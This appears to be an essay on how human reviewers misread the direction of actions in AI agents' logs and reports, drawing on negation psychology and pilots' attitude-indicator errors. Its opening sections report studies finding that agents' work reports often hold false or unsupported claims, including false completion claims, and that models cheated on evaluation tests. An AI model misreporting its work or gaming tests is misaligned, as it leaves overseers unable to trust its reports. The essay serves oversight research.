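# Polarity and sign errors when people review logs of AI agents' actions

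## What an agent's log records, and what a polarity error is

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can edit files, run commands, change settings or place orders, often for long periods with nobody watching. To find out afterwards what it did, people read either a record of its actions or a summary the agent wrote. A polarity error occurs when a reader of either text mistakes an action for its opposite, such as a sale for a purchase or a safeguard switched on for one switched off. No published study seems to have measured how often people make these errors when reading AI agents' records. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as pilots reading instruments, traders reading order records and medical staff reading charts, and whether the findings apply to agents' records has to be judged separately for each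 field.

### The log and the report

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal, uses tools and runs in a loop. A tool is an external function such as a web browser or a code executor. To use one, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments (its inputs). The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the call and returns the result, and the model decides its next step. A task may take a few calls or thousands.

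An agent's action log records each tool call, its arguments and its result. One example is the log kept by Inspect, a framework for testing agents from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's reference page for log entries, *inspect_ai.event*, the entry for a tool call has fields for the function, the arguments, the result, any error, and whether the call failed outright. Other entries cover changes to the state of the task and the decisions of whoever had to approve a call. The direction of an action can appear in almost any of these places, including the function's name, an argument such as `side="sell"`, a true or false value, or a minus sign before a quantity. The error field also matters, because a sell order that returned an error sold nothing.

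Sometimes a log omits the direction of an action altogether. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, has a draft convention for AI systems called *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It recommends recording the tool's name but makes the arguments and the result opt-in, because they can be bulky and sensitive. A log that keeps to these defaults can therefore show that an agent called `place_order` but not whether it bought or sold, and even a careful reader can't recover that from the log.

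The agent report is separate from the log. It is the text, usually the final message, in which the agent describes its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs across 5,851 real coding-agent sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. A report referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, it recovered roughly a fifth of them.

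Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also split the reports into 20,641 separate claims, and 1,075 of those (about 5%) were claims that the agent had *not* done something. These are awkward to check because no single log entry can confirm them. If an agent claims to have edited a file, a reader can look for the matching entry. If it claims to have left the file alone, the researchers counted the claim as supported only when no log entry showed the agent touching the file, so a person checking by hand has to read the whole log.

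### Who reads them, and for what

Users and developers mostly read the agent's report and decide from it what to accept and what to look into, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. Later agents may also continue the work from the same report. Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports against the records and found that 37.24% had at least one claim that was false or that the records did not support. Model developers look for such claims too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it finds in coding work.

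Evaluators, who test agents before or after release, have more reason to read the log itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for doing so. Most tests of agents end in a pass or a fail, and people use the scores to decide on releases, funding and deployment. But an agent may pass by taking a shortcut or fail because the test is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs of a customer-service test with 50 airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the tasks. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

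Their point about safety is the most relevant to polarity. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error and an agent that fails by deleting a whole branch of a code repository get the same score, and only the log distinguishes them. They acknowledge the objections that outcomes are what count in the real world, and that using language models to read long logs brings the old problems into the review itself. They answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right as far as it goes, but their own figures suggest that reading logs correctly may still be difficult. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, including 12 that the human reviewers had passed.

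Two government bodies also review agents' logs as part of their own testing. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, many with logs as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in a tenth of its attempts, which would have looked like a lack of ability from the pass rate alone. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has built AI-based tools for reviewing logs and used them to find and fix cases of models cheating on its tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents the guide by Dubois and colleagues as a joint effort to share what evaluators have learned.

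Auditors are the newest group of readers. *draft birkholz verifiable agent conversations*, a draft standard for records of agent sessions, has separate entry types for a tool call and its result, and a section on what the EU's AI Act, payment-card rules and financial supervisors require of such records. Auditors check whether a firm met its obligations, and their finding can depend on a single word that records whether a control was on or off on a given day.

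### Polarity, and three sample lines

The polarity of a statement is whether it affirms or denies something. The polarity of an action is which of two opposite directions it has, such as buying or selling, enabling or disabling. A polarity error gets either of these wrong, and it is called a sign error when a plus, a minus or a code marks the direction. Two entries that differ only in polarity, such as "Deleted the table" and "Did not delete the table", form a minimal pair, a term from linguistics.

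Three lines will serve as examples throughout:

- `sell 500 shares` (position before the order: 0)
- `set disable_backups=false`
- "Did not delete the staging table."

The first two come from action logs. The third comes from an agent report, since a scaffold records nothing when an agent makes no calls.

The account held no shares before the sale, so the agent sold 500 borrowed shares that it must later buy back. The sale looks like a way out of an investment, as it would be if the account had held 500 shares. Instead, the account is now short, which means that it gains if the price falls and loses if the price rises. (An account that is long gains when the price rises.) If the price rises by $4, the account loses $2,000. The resulting state, meaning how things stand after the action, is a position of minus 500 shares. The minus sign depends on a sign convention, the rule that fixes which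 direction counts as positive and from whose point of view. Here, shares the account owns count as positive and shares it owes count as negative.

After the second line, backups are on because `disable_backups` is set to false. The call turned them on if the value was previously true, and had no effect if it was already false.

The third line concerns a staging table, which holds data temporarily before it moves to its final place in a database. If the sentence is true, a table that existed before the agent's work still exists, unless somebody else removed it. The sentence would be true whether the agent decided against deleting the table, tried and failed, or never considered it.

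### Errors in the action, the record and the reading

A reversal can occur at three points, and the backup setting can illustrate all of them. Suppose a user tells an agent to make sure backups are on before it moves a database. The right call is `set disable_backups=false`.

In an action error, the agent does the opposite of what the user wanted. For example, the user wants backups on, but the agent calls `set disable_backups=true`, which turns them off, and the log records this correctly. In a record error, the agent makes the right call and backups are on, but the log shows them as off. Software seldom garbles a raw argument, so this error more likely comes from code that turns raw values into readable text. AISI's documentation describes tool entries that can include a custom view of a call's input, and a programmer writing such a view could easily map "false" to "backups disabled". In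 a reading error, the call and the log are both correct, but the reader sees "disable" or "false" and concludes that backups are off.

A careful reader can catch reading errors from the log alone, because the correct information is there and a second, slower look will find it, but nothing prompts that second look. Action errors are also visible in the log, but only to a reader who knows what the user asked for. For a similar reason, Kirgis and colleagues insist that a log should include the full instructions, which a bare list of tool calls leaves out. Even the most careful reader will normally miss a record error, because the false entry looks just like a true one. To catch it, somebody has to check the setting itself, unless another part of the log contradicts the entry, as when a later call reads the value back.

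The errors also interact. A reader who misreads a correct entry will think that the agent switched backups off, and may accidentally switch them off while trying to fix this. A reading error on top of an action error is worse. If the agent has disabled backups that the user wanted on, and the reader takes the entry to mean that they are on, everything appears to be in order.

### What is not a polarity error

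It helps to distinguish polarity errors from the many other errors in agents' actions and reports, because they call for different repairs. Suppose an agent is told to sell 500 shares from a position of zero. Selling 50 is an error of size, doing nothing is an omission, and selling 500 shares of a different company is an error of target. Buying 500 shares is a polarity error. In this example it is worse than the omission, because it leaves the account 1,000 shares from where it should be instead of 500. Engineers who look for hazards in chemical plants use similar categories when they ask what would happen if each flow were absent, too high, too low, or reversed.

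Most of the published cases are errors of the other kinds. Yang and colleagues describe an error of size, in a report where the number of pending to-do items went from 6 to 14 when the true total was 10. Stanton and Baber, in *Error by design*, retell the classic case of a wrong target. In the 1940s, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why pilots who had just landed kept retracting the landing gear instead of the flaps. The designer had put two identical switches side by side, and the pilots were making the correct movement on the wrong one.

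False claims of completion are harder to classify. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collects users' accounts of failures, one user found that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files but reported that it had. Strictly, the claim about that file has the wrong polarity, because "updated" is the opposite of "did not update". But the agent did not do the reverse of an update, so the file only needs the missing update and there is nothing to undo. It makes more sense to treat this as an omission that the agent then misreported.

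Because of this overlap, we can also learn little about reversals from existing counts. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims into eleven types, none of which is reversal. The closest type, with 13 claims, covers reports that are wrong about whether an action happened, when it happened or what it changed. The eleven types also cover only faults in what agents write, so they leave out reading errors, which can happen even when a report is accurate.

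### Counting reversals

Lines like `disable_backups=false` are tricky because they reverse the meaning more than once. The final meaning is flipped only if the number of reversals is odd. Here, "backups" alone suggests that backups are on, "disable" changes that to off, and "false" changes it back to on. A hypothetical setting such as `skip_disable_backups=false` has three reversals, so backups end up off.

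The number of reversals in a log line depends on the reader's question. If the reader asks "Did the agent delete the staging table?", the third sample line has one reversal, the word "not", and the answer is no. If the reader asks "Is the table still there?", the line has two, because deleting is also a reversal, and the answer is yes.

A reader's mistakes combine in the same way. Misreading one element gives the wrong overall meaning, but two misreadings cancel out, and the reader reaches the right answer by luck. The same thing can happen in a parity check, a simple way to detect errors in transmitted data. As *Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault Tolerance* (2021) explains, the sender adds one bit to make the number of 1s in the message even. If the receiver counts an odd number, a bit has flipped in transit. Two flips leave the count even, so the receiver doesn't detect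 them.

Suppose that a line has *k* elements that carry polarity, and that a reader misreads each with probability *e*, independently of the others. Score an element +1 if the reader gets it right and −1 if not. The average score of one element is (1 − *e*) − *e*, or 1 − 2*e*. Multiplying the scores of all *k* elements gives +1 when the overall reading is right and −1 when it is wrong, and because the elements are independent, the average of this product is (1 − 2*e*)^*k*. If *P* is the chance of a wrong overall reading, the same average is also 1 − 2*P*. Hence:

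*P* = (1 − (1 − 2*e*)^*k*) / 2

With *e* = 0.05 and *k* = 3, this is (1 − 0.9³) / 2 = (1 − 0.729) / 2 = 0.1355, or about 13.6%. A single element gives 5%, two give 9.5%, and ten give almost 33%. As elements are added, the figure approaches 50%, which is no better than chance. Cryptographers call the general result the piling-up lemma, and *The decoding failure probability of MDPC codes* (2018) uses it for the chance that a parity check in an error-correcting code gives wrong information.

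The 5% is an illustration, and independence is an assumption. If misreadings always came in pairs, they would cancel and the overall reading would never be wrong. If they never coincided, the chance of a wrong overall reading for three elements would be 15%, the maximum possible when each element has a 5% error rate. The 13.6% that independence gives is therefore near the top of the possible range. The assumption that *e* stays the same as *k* grows is more doubtful. A reader tracking three reversals may well misread each one more often than a reader tracking only one, and then 13.6% would be too low.

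## How people read "not"

The word "not" is the simplest way to reverse the meaning of a line of text. Psychologists have studied how people process it since the late 1950s, mostly by timing them as they judge whether short sentences are true. People are nearly always slower when a sentence contains "not", and in several experiments they also make more mistakes. Whether this also happens when people read an agent's report depends partly on the cause, which psychologists still disagree about.

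### The task and its four conditions

The psychologist Peter Wason asked people to complete statements such as "… is not an odd number". Those who could describe how they did it said they had removed the negative. Some ignored "not" and then reversed their answer, while others read "not odd" as "even". *Verifying Negative Sentences* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) calls the first method the two-step procedure and the second the one-step procedure.

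In 1972 Herbert Clark and William Chase published the version of the task that most later researchers copied. A person sees a sentence about a star and a plus sign, along with a picture that has one of them above the other, and presses a key for "true" or "false". The sentence may be affirmative or negative, and it may be true or false, which makes four conditions. (A "false negative" here is a negative sentence that is false. It has nothing to do with a test that misses something.)

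MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, gave the task to 70 students. The students read each sentence for as long as they liked, then pressed a key to see the picture. They spent 1,575 milliseconds on an affirmative sentence and 2,203 on a negative one. Cheng and Huang (1980), in *The process of verifying affirmative and negative sentences against pictures*, tested 30 students in Taiwan with Chinese sentences about the colour of some dots, showing the sentence and the picture together.

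| Condition | Example, for a picture of a star above a plus | Errors, Cheng and Huang | Errors, MacLeod and colleagues | Time to judge the picture, MacLeod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | "The star is above the plus" | 2.9% | 7.0% | 773 ms |
| False affirmative | "The plus is above the star" | 4.5% | 7.9% | 972 ms |
| False negative | "The star is not above the plus" | 11.0% | 9.8% | 1,195 ms |
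| True negative | "The plus is not above the star" | 14.5% | 13.2% | 1,172 ms |

Both groups made the most errors on true negatives. An honest agent writes a true negative when it reports "Did not delete the staging table" and the reader can see that the table is still there.

### Clark and Chase's comparison model

Clark and Chase explained the order of difficulty with a model in which the reader compares the sentence with the picture piece by piece. Take the true negative from the table, "The plus is not above the star", with a star above a plus:

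1. The reader stores the sentence as a core, *plus above star*, inside a marker, *not*.
2. The reader stores the picture in the same format, as *star above plus*. Pictures always get an affirmative marker, because a picture can't show what isn't the case.
3. The answer starts out as "true".
4. The reader compares the two cores. They differ, so the answer flips to "false".
5. The reader compares the two markers. They differ as well, so the answer flips back to "true".
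6. The reader presses "true".

Each flip takes time, and a true negative is the only condition with two. "The star is not above the plus" is a false negative when the star is above the plus. The cores match and only the markers differ, so the answer flips once, to "false". A false affirmative also has one flip, because the cores differ, and a true affirmative has none. In the model, negative sentences also take longer to store, which is why a false negative takes longer than a false affirmative although both have one flip.

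Under the model, then, readers of a true negative have to get two reversals right, as they do with `disable_backups=false`.

The model's arithmetic is less well supported than the order. If a mismatch between the cores adds a fixed amount of time, it should add the same amount with or without a "not". In another experiment, Cheng and Huang found that it added 199 milliseconds in affirmative sentences and only 120 in negative ones. They concluded that the mental operations may overlap instead of running one after another. They also found that the mismatch between cores caused hardly any errors, whereas "not" caused many, and suggested that the two rely on different processes.

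The error rates can also be used to check the formula for combined misreadings, which assumed that each misreading is independent of the others. When the sources of error have different rates, their (1 − 2*e*) terms still multiply. Suppose that readers make some slips in every condition, that a mismatch between cores adds a second source of error, and that "not" adds a third. The false affirmatives then contain the first two sources and the false negatives contain the first and third. Multiplying those two conditions and dividing by the true affirmatives, so as not to count the general slips twice, gives the prediction for true negatives. With MacLeod and colleagues' figures:

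1 − 2*P* = (0.842 × 0.804) / 0.860 = 0.787, so *P* = 10.6%

The students actually got 13.2% wrong. For Cheng and Huang's figures, the predicted error rate is 12.3% and the observed rate is 14.5%. Cheng and Huang had only 240 judgements in each condition, so their gap could easily be chance, but MacLeod and colleagues had over 2,000. Their result is consistent with the idea that readers handle each reversal less reliably when they have to track two than when they have only one.

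Not everybody seems to follow the model. In MacLeod and colleagues' data, true negatives were slightly faster than false negatives, the opposite of what the model predicts. The model described most of the individual students well but a smaller group badly, and the students in that group had clearly better spatial ability. According to Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod (1980), such people read the sentence, imagine the picture it leads them to expect, and compare the real picture with the imagined one. Wang and colleagues add in their review that these readers spend longer on a negative sentence but then judge the picture quickly, and the "not" doesn't slow that judgment.

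More time helps other readers do the same. When Tversky (1975) showed the sentence and the picture together, negatives took longer to judge than affirmatives, as usual. When she showed the sentence five seconds before the picture, negatives took no longer.

### Brain responses to a denied word

Response times show only the end of the process, so to see what happens earlier, researchers record the brain's electrical activity while people read. A negative wave called the N400 appears about 400 milliseconds after each meaningful word, and it is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, give the standard example, "He spread the warm bread with socks", in which "socks" produces a large N400.

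In 1983 Ira Fischler and colleagues used the N400 to study negation. According to *Dogs Cannot Bark* (Herbert and Kübler, 2011), people read sentences such as "A robin is not a tree" and "A robin is not a bird", and had less than a second to judge them. "Tree" produced the larger N400, just as it does in "A robin is a tree". If readers had taken in the "not" by the time they reached the last word, "bird" should have produced the larger N400, because it makes the sentence false.

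Other groups have repeated the finding with different sentences. Carolin Dudschig and colleagues, whose work Haase and colleagues review, used German sentences about whether zebras, ladybirds and thoughts are stripy. To test whether "not" comes too late in the sentence for readers to use it, they also tried putting it near the start. Sentences that began "It is not true that…" gave the same result as those with "not" in the middle.

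This looks inconsistent with another experiment that Herbert and Kübler describe, in which extra time did help. People read a negated sentence and then saw a picture. When the picture followed after 300 milliseconds, the N400 did not reflect the negation, but after 1,500 milliseconds it reflected whether the sentence was true. The results probably differ because the extra time came at different points. A reader who has seen only "It is not true that" doesn't yet know what to deny, whereas in the picture experiment the pause came after the whole sentence. If that is right, putting NOT at the start of a log line helps readers little, and pausing at the end of the line helps them more.

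However, the N400 may simply reflect how closely two words are associated, in which case we learn little from it about how people understand the sentence. "Robin" and "bird" often occur together, while "robin" and "tree" are different kinds of thing. Haase and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing "George Clooney is not an actor" with "George Clooney is not a singer", because acting and singing are similar professions. For the negative sentences, they found only a statistically non-significant trend in the same direction as Fischler's results.

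In *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021) removed the word associations by using coloured and patterned shapes, since white is no more associated with squares than with circles. They measured answers instead of brain waves, and their 40 participants were still least accurate on true negatives, even when the last word of the sentence was easy to predict. So word association can't fully explain the difficulty. Rück and colleagues also warn that arguments from the N400 can be circular. Some researchers assume that readers use "not" at once and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others assume that the N400 would reflect it and test whether readers use "not" at once.

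The N400 recordings suggest that readers briefly have the denied content in mind without the denial, and a reader who moves on during that period could take away only that content. The N400 doesn't measure misreading, however, and someone whose brain responds to "tree" as a misfit can still press the right key a moment later.

### Why "not" is hard

One explanation is that readers have to represent the positive before they can deny it. To understand "the door is not open", they think of an open door and then reject it. This would explain why so many people check the positive first and then reverse the answer, and why early brain responses look as if "not" were missing. The evidence against it is that some readers seem to skip the first step. Defenders reply that those readers are using a special strategy for the task, such as translating the negative into a positive, or that the experiment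 measured responses too late to catch the first step.

The other explanation is that the experiments used unnatural sentences. People usually deny things that somebody has suggested, expected or feared, so they have little reason to say that a robin is not a tree. Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg tested this in 2008 by comparing denials that had a point with denials that didn't. In "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous", the opening makes danger a reasonable thing to deny. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" gives no reason for the denial. Haase and colleagues report that the N400 varied with the truth of the sentence in the first kind but not in the second. However, context doesn't always remove the difficulty. *Production of Sentential Negation in German and Italian Non-fluent Aphasia* (Fyndanis, Miceli and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Ming Xiang and colleagues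 in which negative sentences were harder regardless of how informative they were.

Wang and colleagues try to reconcile the two by arguing that readers work out what a sentence means and what question it answers at the same time. A bare negative is a strong clue that somebody thought the positive might be true, so readers turn their attention to the positive. On this view, readers think of the positive because of the context they infer, and a different context should prevent that.

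To test this, they gave people one of two questions and then showed them a picture of two fruits, one peeled and one not. After "Is the apple peeled?", people judged the answer "It is" or "It isn't". After "Which one isn't peeled?", they judged the answer "The apple". The first question makes the reader think of a peeled apple, while the second presupposes that something is unpeeled.

The timing changed as predicted. When people judge a negative directly, they should be faster if it is true, as they are with affirmatives. When they check the positive first, a true negative loses that advantage, because its positive is false and takes longer to check. True negatives had no advantage after "Is the apple peeled?" but did after "Which one isn't peeled?" Of the 57 people in the analysis, 34 showed the two-step pattern after the first kind of question but not after the second. This is hard to explain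 by saying that some people always read negatives in two steps.

People were right 96% of the time on affirmatives and 88% on negatives, and the type of question made no significant difference to accuracy. They were also slower on negatives after both types of question. The design may partly explain this, because after "Which one isn't peeled?" the "isn't" disappeared from the screen before the picture appeared, and people had to remember it. The experiment is good evidence that context changes how people read a negative, but it provides no evidence that context makes them more accurate.

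How people read a negative also depends on whether it has one clear opposite. A door that is not closed is open, but a coat that is not red could be any other colour. Wang and colleagues review an experiment by Ruth Mayo and colleagues in which people relied on the positive only for negatives like "not red", which have no single opposite. Judith Kroll and Alice Corrigan got a similar effect by adding a few pictures with the star and the plus side by side. "Not above" then no longer had to mean "below", and fewer people used the one-step procedure.

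### From pictures to logs

People who take longer to read "not" often still read it correctly, so the delays alone don't show that people will misread it in an agent's report. Fyndanis and colleagues point out that the extra time negation takes does not always show up in accuracy. The experiments above do show extra errors, about four percentage points in MacLeod and colleagues' study, eight in Wang and colleagues' and nine in Cheng and Huang's, but the experimenters had told people to answer as fast as they could. Somebody reviewing a log can stop and reread, and Tversky's result suggests that a few seconds are enough to remove the delay.

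On the other hand, some of the experimental conditions were easier than a reviewer's. MacLeod and colleagues told their students after every judgement whether they had been right, while a person who misreads a log entry usually isn't told. Wang and colleagues excluded seven of their 64 participants for getting more than a fifth of the answers wrong. And a reviewer with thousands of lines to get through may well read about as fast as the participants did. It seems reasonable to expect that fast readers will make more errors on negative lines than on affirmative ones, but the difference could be negligible or larger than in the laboratory, or anywhere in between.

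The inference also assumes that reading a report is like judging a sentence against a picture. Tanenhaus, Carroll and Bever (1976), in *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, object that models like Clark and Chase's describe, at best, how people check a sentence they have already understood. Someone who reads a report to find out what happened has nothing to check it against. Some evidence suggests that the difficulty goes beyond checking. Rück and colleagues describe an experiment in which people only had to say whether the objects in a picture had appeared in the sentence, and response times still followed the usual pattern.

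The objection is much weaker for a reviewer who compares an agent's claims with the log or with the system itself, because that is a checking task. The two kinds of error on negatives then have different consequences. A reviewer who misjudges a true negative rejects an honest denial and wastes time on a table that is safe, while one who misjudges a false negative accepts an untrue denial. Cheng and Huang's students misjudged true negatives 14.5% of the time and false negatives 11.0% of the time, so the more harmful error was somewhat less common.

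Context also makes a negative sentence easier to understand. A user who told an agent to leave the staging table alone already wants to know whether the agent deleted it, so "Did not delete the staging table" is easy to follow. An auditor who finds the same sentence months later through a keyword search lacks that context. Mixing negative sentences with affirmative ones also makes them harder to read. When Cheng and Huang presented negative sentences in a separate block and warned people beforehand, errors fell from 11.0% to 7.1% on false negative sentences and from 14.5% to 9.2% on true ones. Reports usually mix what the agent did with what it didn't do.

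Extending these results from the word "not" to the other ways a log can reverse a meaning is the weakest step, because none of the experiments tested a value such as `false`, a minus sign or a verb such as "disable". The results apply fairly directly to the third sample line, "Did not delete the staging table", but only by analogy to `disable_backups=false`.

### Which log sentences should be hardest

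If readers always have to represent the positive first, every "not" is a risk, regardless of who reads it or what they expect. The worst lines would be those with no single opposite. "The agent did not set the log level to 'warning'" leaves several possible levels, so a reader can't replace it with a simple positive description. "Did not delete the staging table" should be easier, because the table either exists or it doesn't. Errors should also be mostly in one direction, with hurried readers dropping the "not" and remembering a deletion. How much that matters depends on the verb, because dropping the "not" from "did not delete the backups" causes a false alarm, while dropping it from "did not enable the backups" gives false reassurance.

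If the trouble is a lack of context, the worst log line is a denial that nobody asked for. When an agent fixing a spelling mistake on a web page reports "Did not modify the billing records", the reader wonders why billing came up and may be left with a vague impression that something happened to it. The same sentence should cause no trouble if the agent had been told "Don't touch billing".

In Wang and colleagues' account, the reader's question also matters. A reviewer who asks "Did the agent delete the staging table?" already has the deletion in mind when they start reading, so they should be more likely to take the two-step route than one who asks "Which tables did the agent leave alone?" But Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that the second reviewer may make just as many mistakes.

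The explanations' predictions differ most clearly for a denial that responds to an explicit instruction, such as "Did not delete the staging table" after "Don't delete the staging table". If "not" is hard to read only because context is missing, people should read that line as easily as "Kept the staging table". If they must first imagine the deletion, "Kept the staging table" should still be easier.

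## Seeing the direction one expects

Knowing an agent's instructions makes its denials easier to read, but instructions and plans also lead readers to expect certain actions, and sometimes an agent does the opposite of what it planned. The best measurements of what readers do when this happens come from aviation. People confuse left and right on one cockpit instrument, and a pilot who does so immediately steers the wrong way.

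### An instrument that people read backwards

The attitude indicator, or artificial horizon, shows how far an aircraft is banked (tilted to one side) and whether its nose points up or down. Pilots depend on it in cloud or at night, when they can't see the real horizon. In the usual design, an aircraft symbol stays fixed in the middle and a horizon line moves behind it, much as the real horizon seems to tilt when a pilot looks out of a banked aircraft.

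When an aircraft banks left, the horizon line on the cockpit display slopes down to the right. A pilot who mistakes that line for the aircraft's wings sees a bank to the right and rolls left to correct it, which makes the real bank steeper. This is called a roll reversal error. The display is accurate, but the pilot has misread its sign convention, taking the tilt of the world relative to the aircraft for the tilt of the aircraft relative to the world.

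According to Johnson and Roscoe's *What Moves, the Airplane or the World?* (1970), the naval flight surgeon John Poppen defended the moving-horizon display in 1936 as a porthole onto the real horizon. In 1947 Walter Grether explained why it might not work as one. Outside, the horizon is a huge, still background, and the aircraft moves against it. In the cockpit, the instrument panel becomes the still background, and the thin horizon line looks like an object moving in front of it. People also expect the moving part of a display to go the way they push the control, but when a pilot rolls left, the line turns to the right.

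Also in 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published a US military survey of 270 errors that pilots had made in reading instruments. In 19 of them, the pilot mistook a left bank for a right one, or the reverse. One pilot glanced away during a steep turn, looked back at the indicator and rolled the wrong way until the aircraft was almost on its side. We can't tell how often pilots misread the indicator, because nobody counted the times they read it correctly.

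### When the instrument contradicts the pilot

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2020), in *Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots*, deliberately led people to expect the aircraft to be banked a particular way, which most earlier experimenters had tried to avoid. Twenty non-pilots from an aerospace engineering faculty flew a simulator along winding routes through mountains in poor visibility, with a view outside but no attitude indicator. After about a minute, in the middle of a turn, the experimenter told them to hold the aircraft steady. The view went black, and two seconds later the attitude indicator appeared. The participants had to level the wings at once and had been told to trust the instrument.

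In 18 of the 22 runs, the instrument showed the bank participants had just been flying, so they came to expect a match. It showed the opposite bank in two runs and level flight, which needed no correction, in the other two. In a separate session, participants levelled the wings without flying first, so they had only the display to go on.

When participants had no expectation, they rolled the wrong way 6.7% of the time. When the instrument showed the opposite of what they expected, they rolled the wrong way 75% of the time, and all 20 participants made this error in at least one of their two runs of this kind. In 30% of the runs where the instrument showed level flight, they still moved the stick to correct the turn they remembered.

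That 30% helps separate misreading the display from not reading it. A level display has no tilted line to mistake for wings, so these people had probably acted before reading it. If the same share acted without reading in the opposite runs, then people read the display in the other 70%, and misreading accounts for the remaining 45 percentage points of error. On that estimate, people who read the display saw the opposite of what it showed nearly two-thirds of the time (45 out of 70). This is rough because there were only 40 runs of each kind.

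Eighteen of the 20 people said afterwards that they had noticed the mismatches, but noticing did not protect them much. The error rate was 80% on the first opposite run and 65% on the second, a difference that could be chance. A correct expectation didn't help either, as people rolled the wrong way 7.3% of the time in the matching runs, about as often as with no expectation.

A wrong expectation can also come from bodily sensation. The inner ear doesn't detect a slow roll, so a pilot can drift into a bank without noticing, feel only the quick movement that partly corrects it, and conclude that the aircraft is now banked the other way. Pilots call this illusion the leans. Landman, Davies and colleagues produced it in a light aircraft with 40 blindfolded non-pilots, who then took off the blindfold and levelled the wings using the attitude indicator (*In-flight Spatial Disorientation Induces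 Roll Reversal Errors when Using the Attitude Indicator*, 2019). Van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues did much the same with 18 airline pilots in a moving simulator (*Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, 2020). The table shows how often people's first movement was in the wrong direction.

| Participants | No misleading cue | Instrument showed the opposite bank | Instrument showed level flight |
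|---|---|---|---|
| 20 non-pilots, fixed simulator | 6.7% | 75% | 30% |
| 40 non-pilots, light aircraft | 23% | 58% | 63% |
| 18 airline pilots, moving simulator | 6.9% | 19.4% | 0% |

In the light aircraft, participants did as badly when the instrument showed level flight as when it showed the opposite bank, so Landman and colleagues found no evidence that participants had misread it. Participants may just have acted on what they felt. When the instrument showed the opposite bank, their wrong responses came sooner than their right ones, after an average of 0.39 seconds compared with 0.67. The researchers suggest that pilots should look twice before acting.

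The airline pilots are better evidence about misreading. None of them made a wrong movement when the instrument showed level flight, so they were evidently looking at it, but misleading motion nearly tripled their errors. Seven of the 18 rolled the wrong way the first time the instrument contradicted the motion, and none did by the fourth time. Pilots with about 17,000 flying hours did no better than pilots with about 2,300, though the groups were small. The error rate without misleading motion was 6.9%, within the range of 5.1% to 8.7% found in earlier simulator studies of pilots.

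The leans may have contributed to the crash of Flash Airlines flight 604 shortly after a night take-off. As Landman and colleagues recount, the first officer correctly told the captain that the aircraft had gone from a left turn into a right one. The captain expressed surprise, but moments later he made the bank steeper and lost control.

### Attempts to redesign the display

If pilots make reversals because the wrong part of the picture moves, a display could keep the horizon still and tilt the aircraft symbol instead. Johnson and Roscoe review trials of this design from 1945 to 1963. Most of the trials favoured it, but a heading near the end of the review describes the evidence as "flimsy". In 1955 the firm Dunlap and Associates tested former pilots, who made 136 reversals with the moving horizon they had once flown with and 38 with the unfamiliar moving aircraft. But in a 1954 test that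 simulated gusts in level flight, experienced Air Force pilots made more reversals with the moving aircraft than with the moving horizon, while beginners made fewer. The experimenters attributed the experienced pilots' result to habit.

Later results are also inconclusive. Müller, Roche and Manzey (2019) found that novices did equally well with either design after practice. In Gross and Manzey's *Enhancing Spatial Orientation in Novice Pilots*, 30 complete beginners recovered from sudden banks a total of 480 times with each of four displays. They rolled the wrong way 78 times with the moving aircraft and 69 times with the moving horizon. With two hybrid displays, where both the aircraft symbol and the horizon moved, the counts were 46 and 37. Only the better hybrid's improvement over the standard moving horizon was statistically significant.

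Changing which part moves would mean retraining pilots, who might make new errors in the meantime. Other researchers have therefore kept the moving horizon and tried to make it look more like a background. In *Stereoscopic Depth Cues for Enhancing Pilot Interpretation of the Artificial Horizon*, Arrundell, Landman and colleagues put the aircraft symbol on a separate layer in front of the horizon. In *Improving Bank Angle Representation of the Attitude Indicator*, Van Droogenbroeck, Landman and colleagues (2025) added haze, a shadow and perspective lines on the ground. Neither change significantly reduced reversals, and people responded slightly more slowly. But more than half of the 25 airline pilots who tried the second display preferred it.

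A more direct aid, a large red arrow, worked much better. Gershzohn (2001) tested it in *Unusual Attitude Recovery Using the Roll Arrow*, as part of a NASA research programme. The arrow appears when the aircraft is at an abnormal angle and points the way to roll. Pilots made 90% fewer errors with it than with the other designs in the study. They didn't have to work out what the tilted line stood for, as they still did with the depth cues. Even so, Landman and colleagues recommend testing such aids on people who expect the wrong direction, because a display may help those people much less.

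### Repairing a sentence

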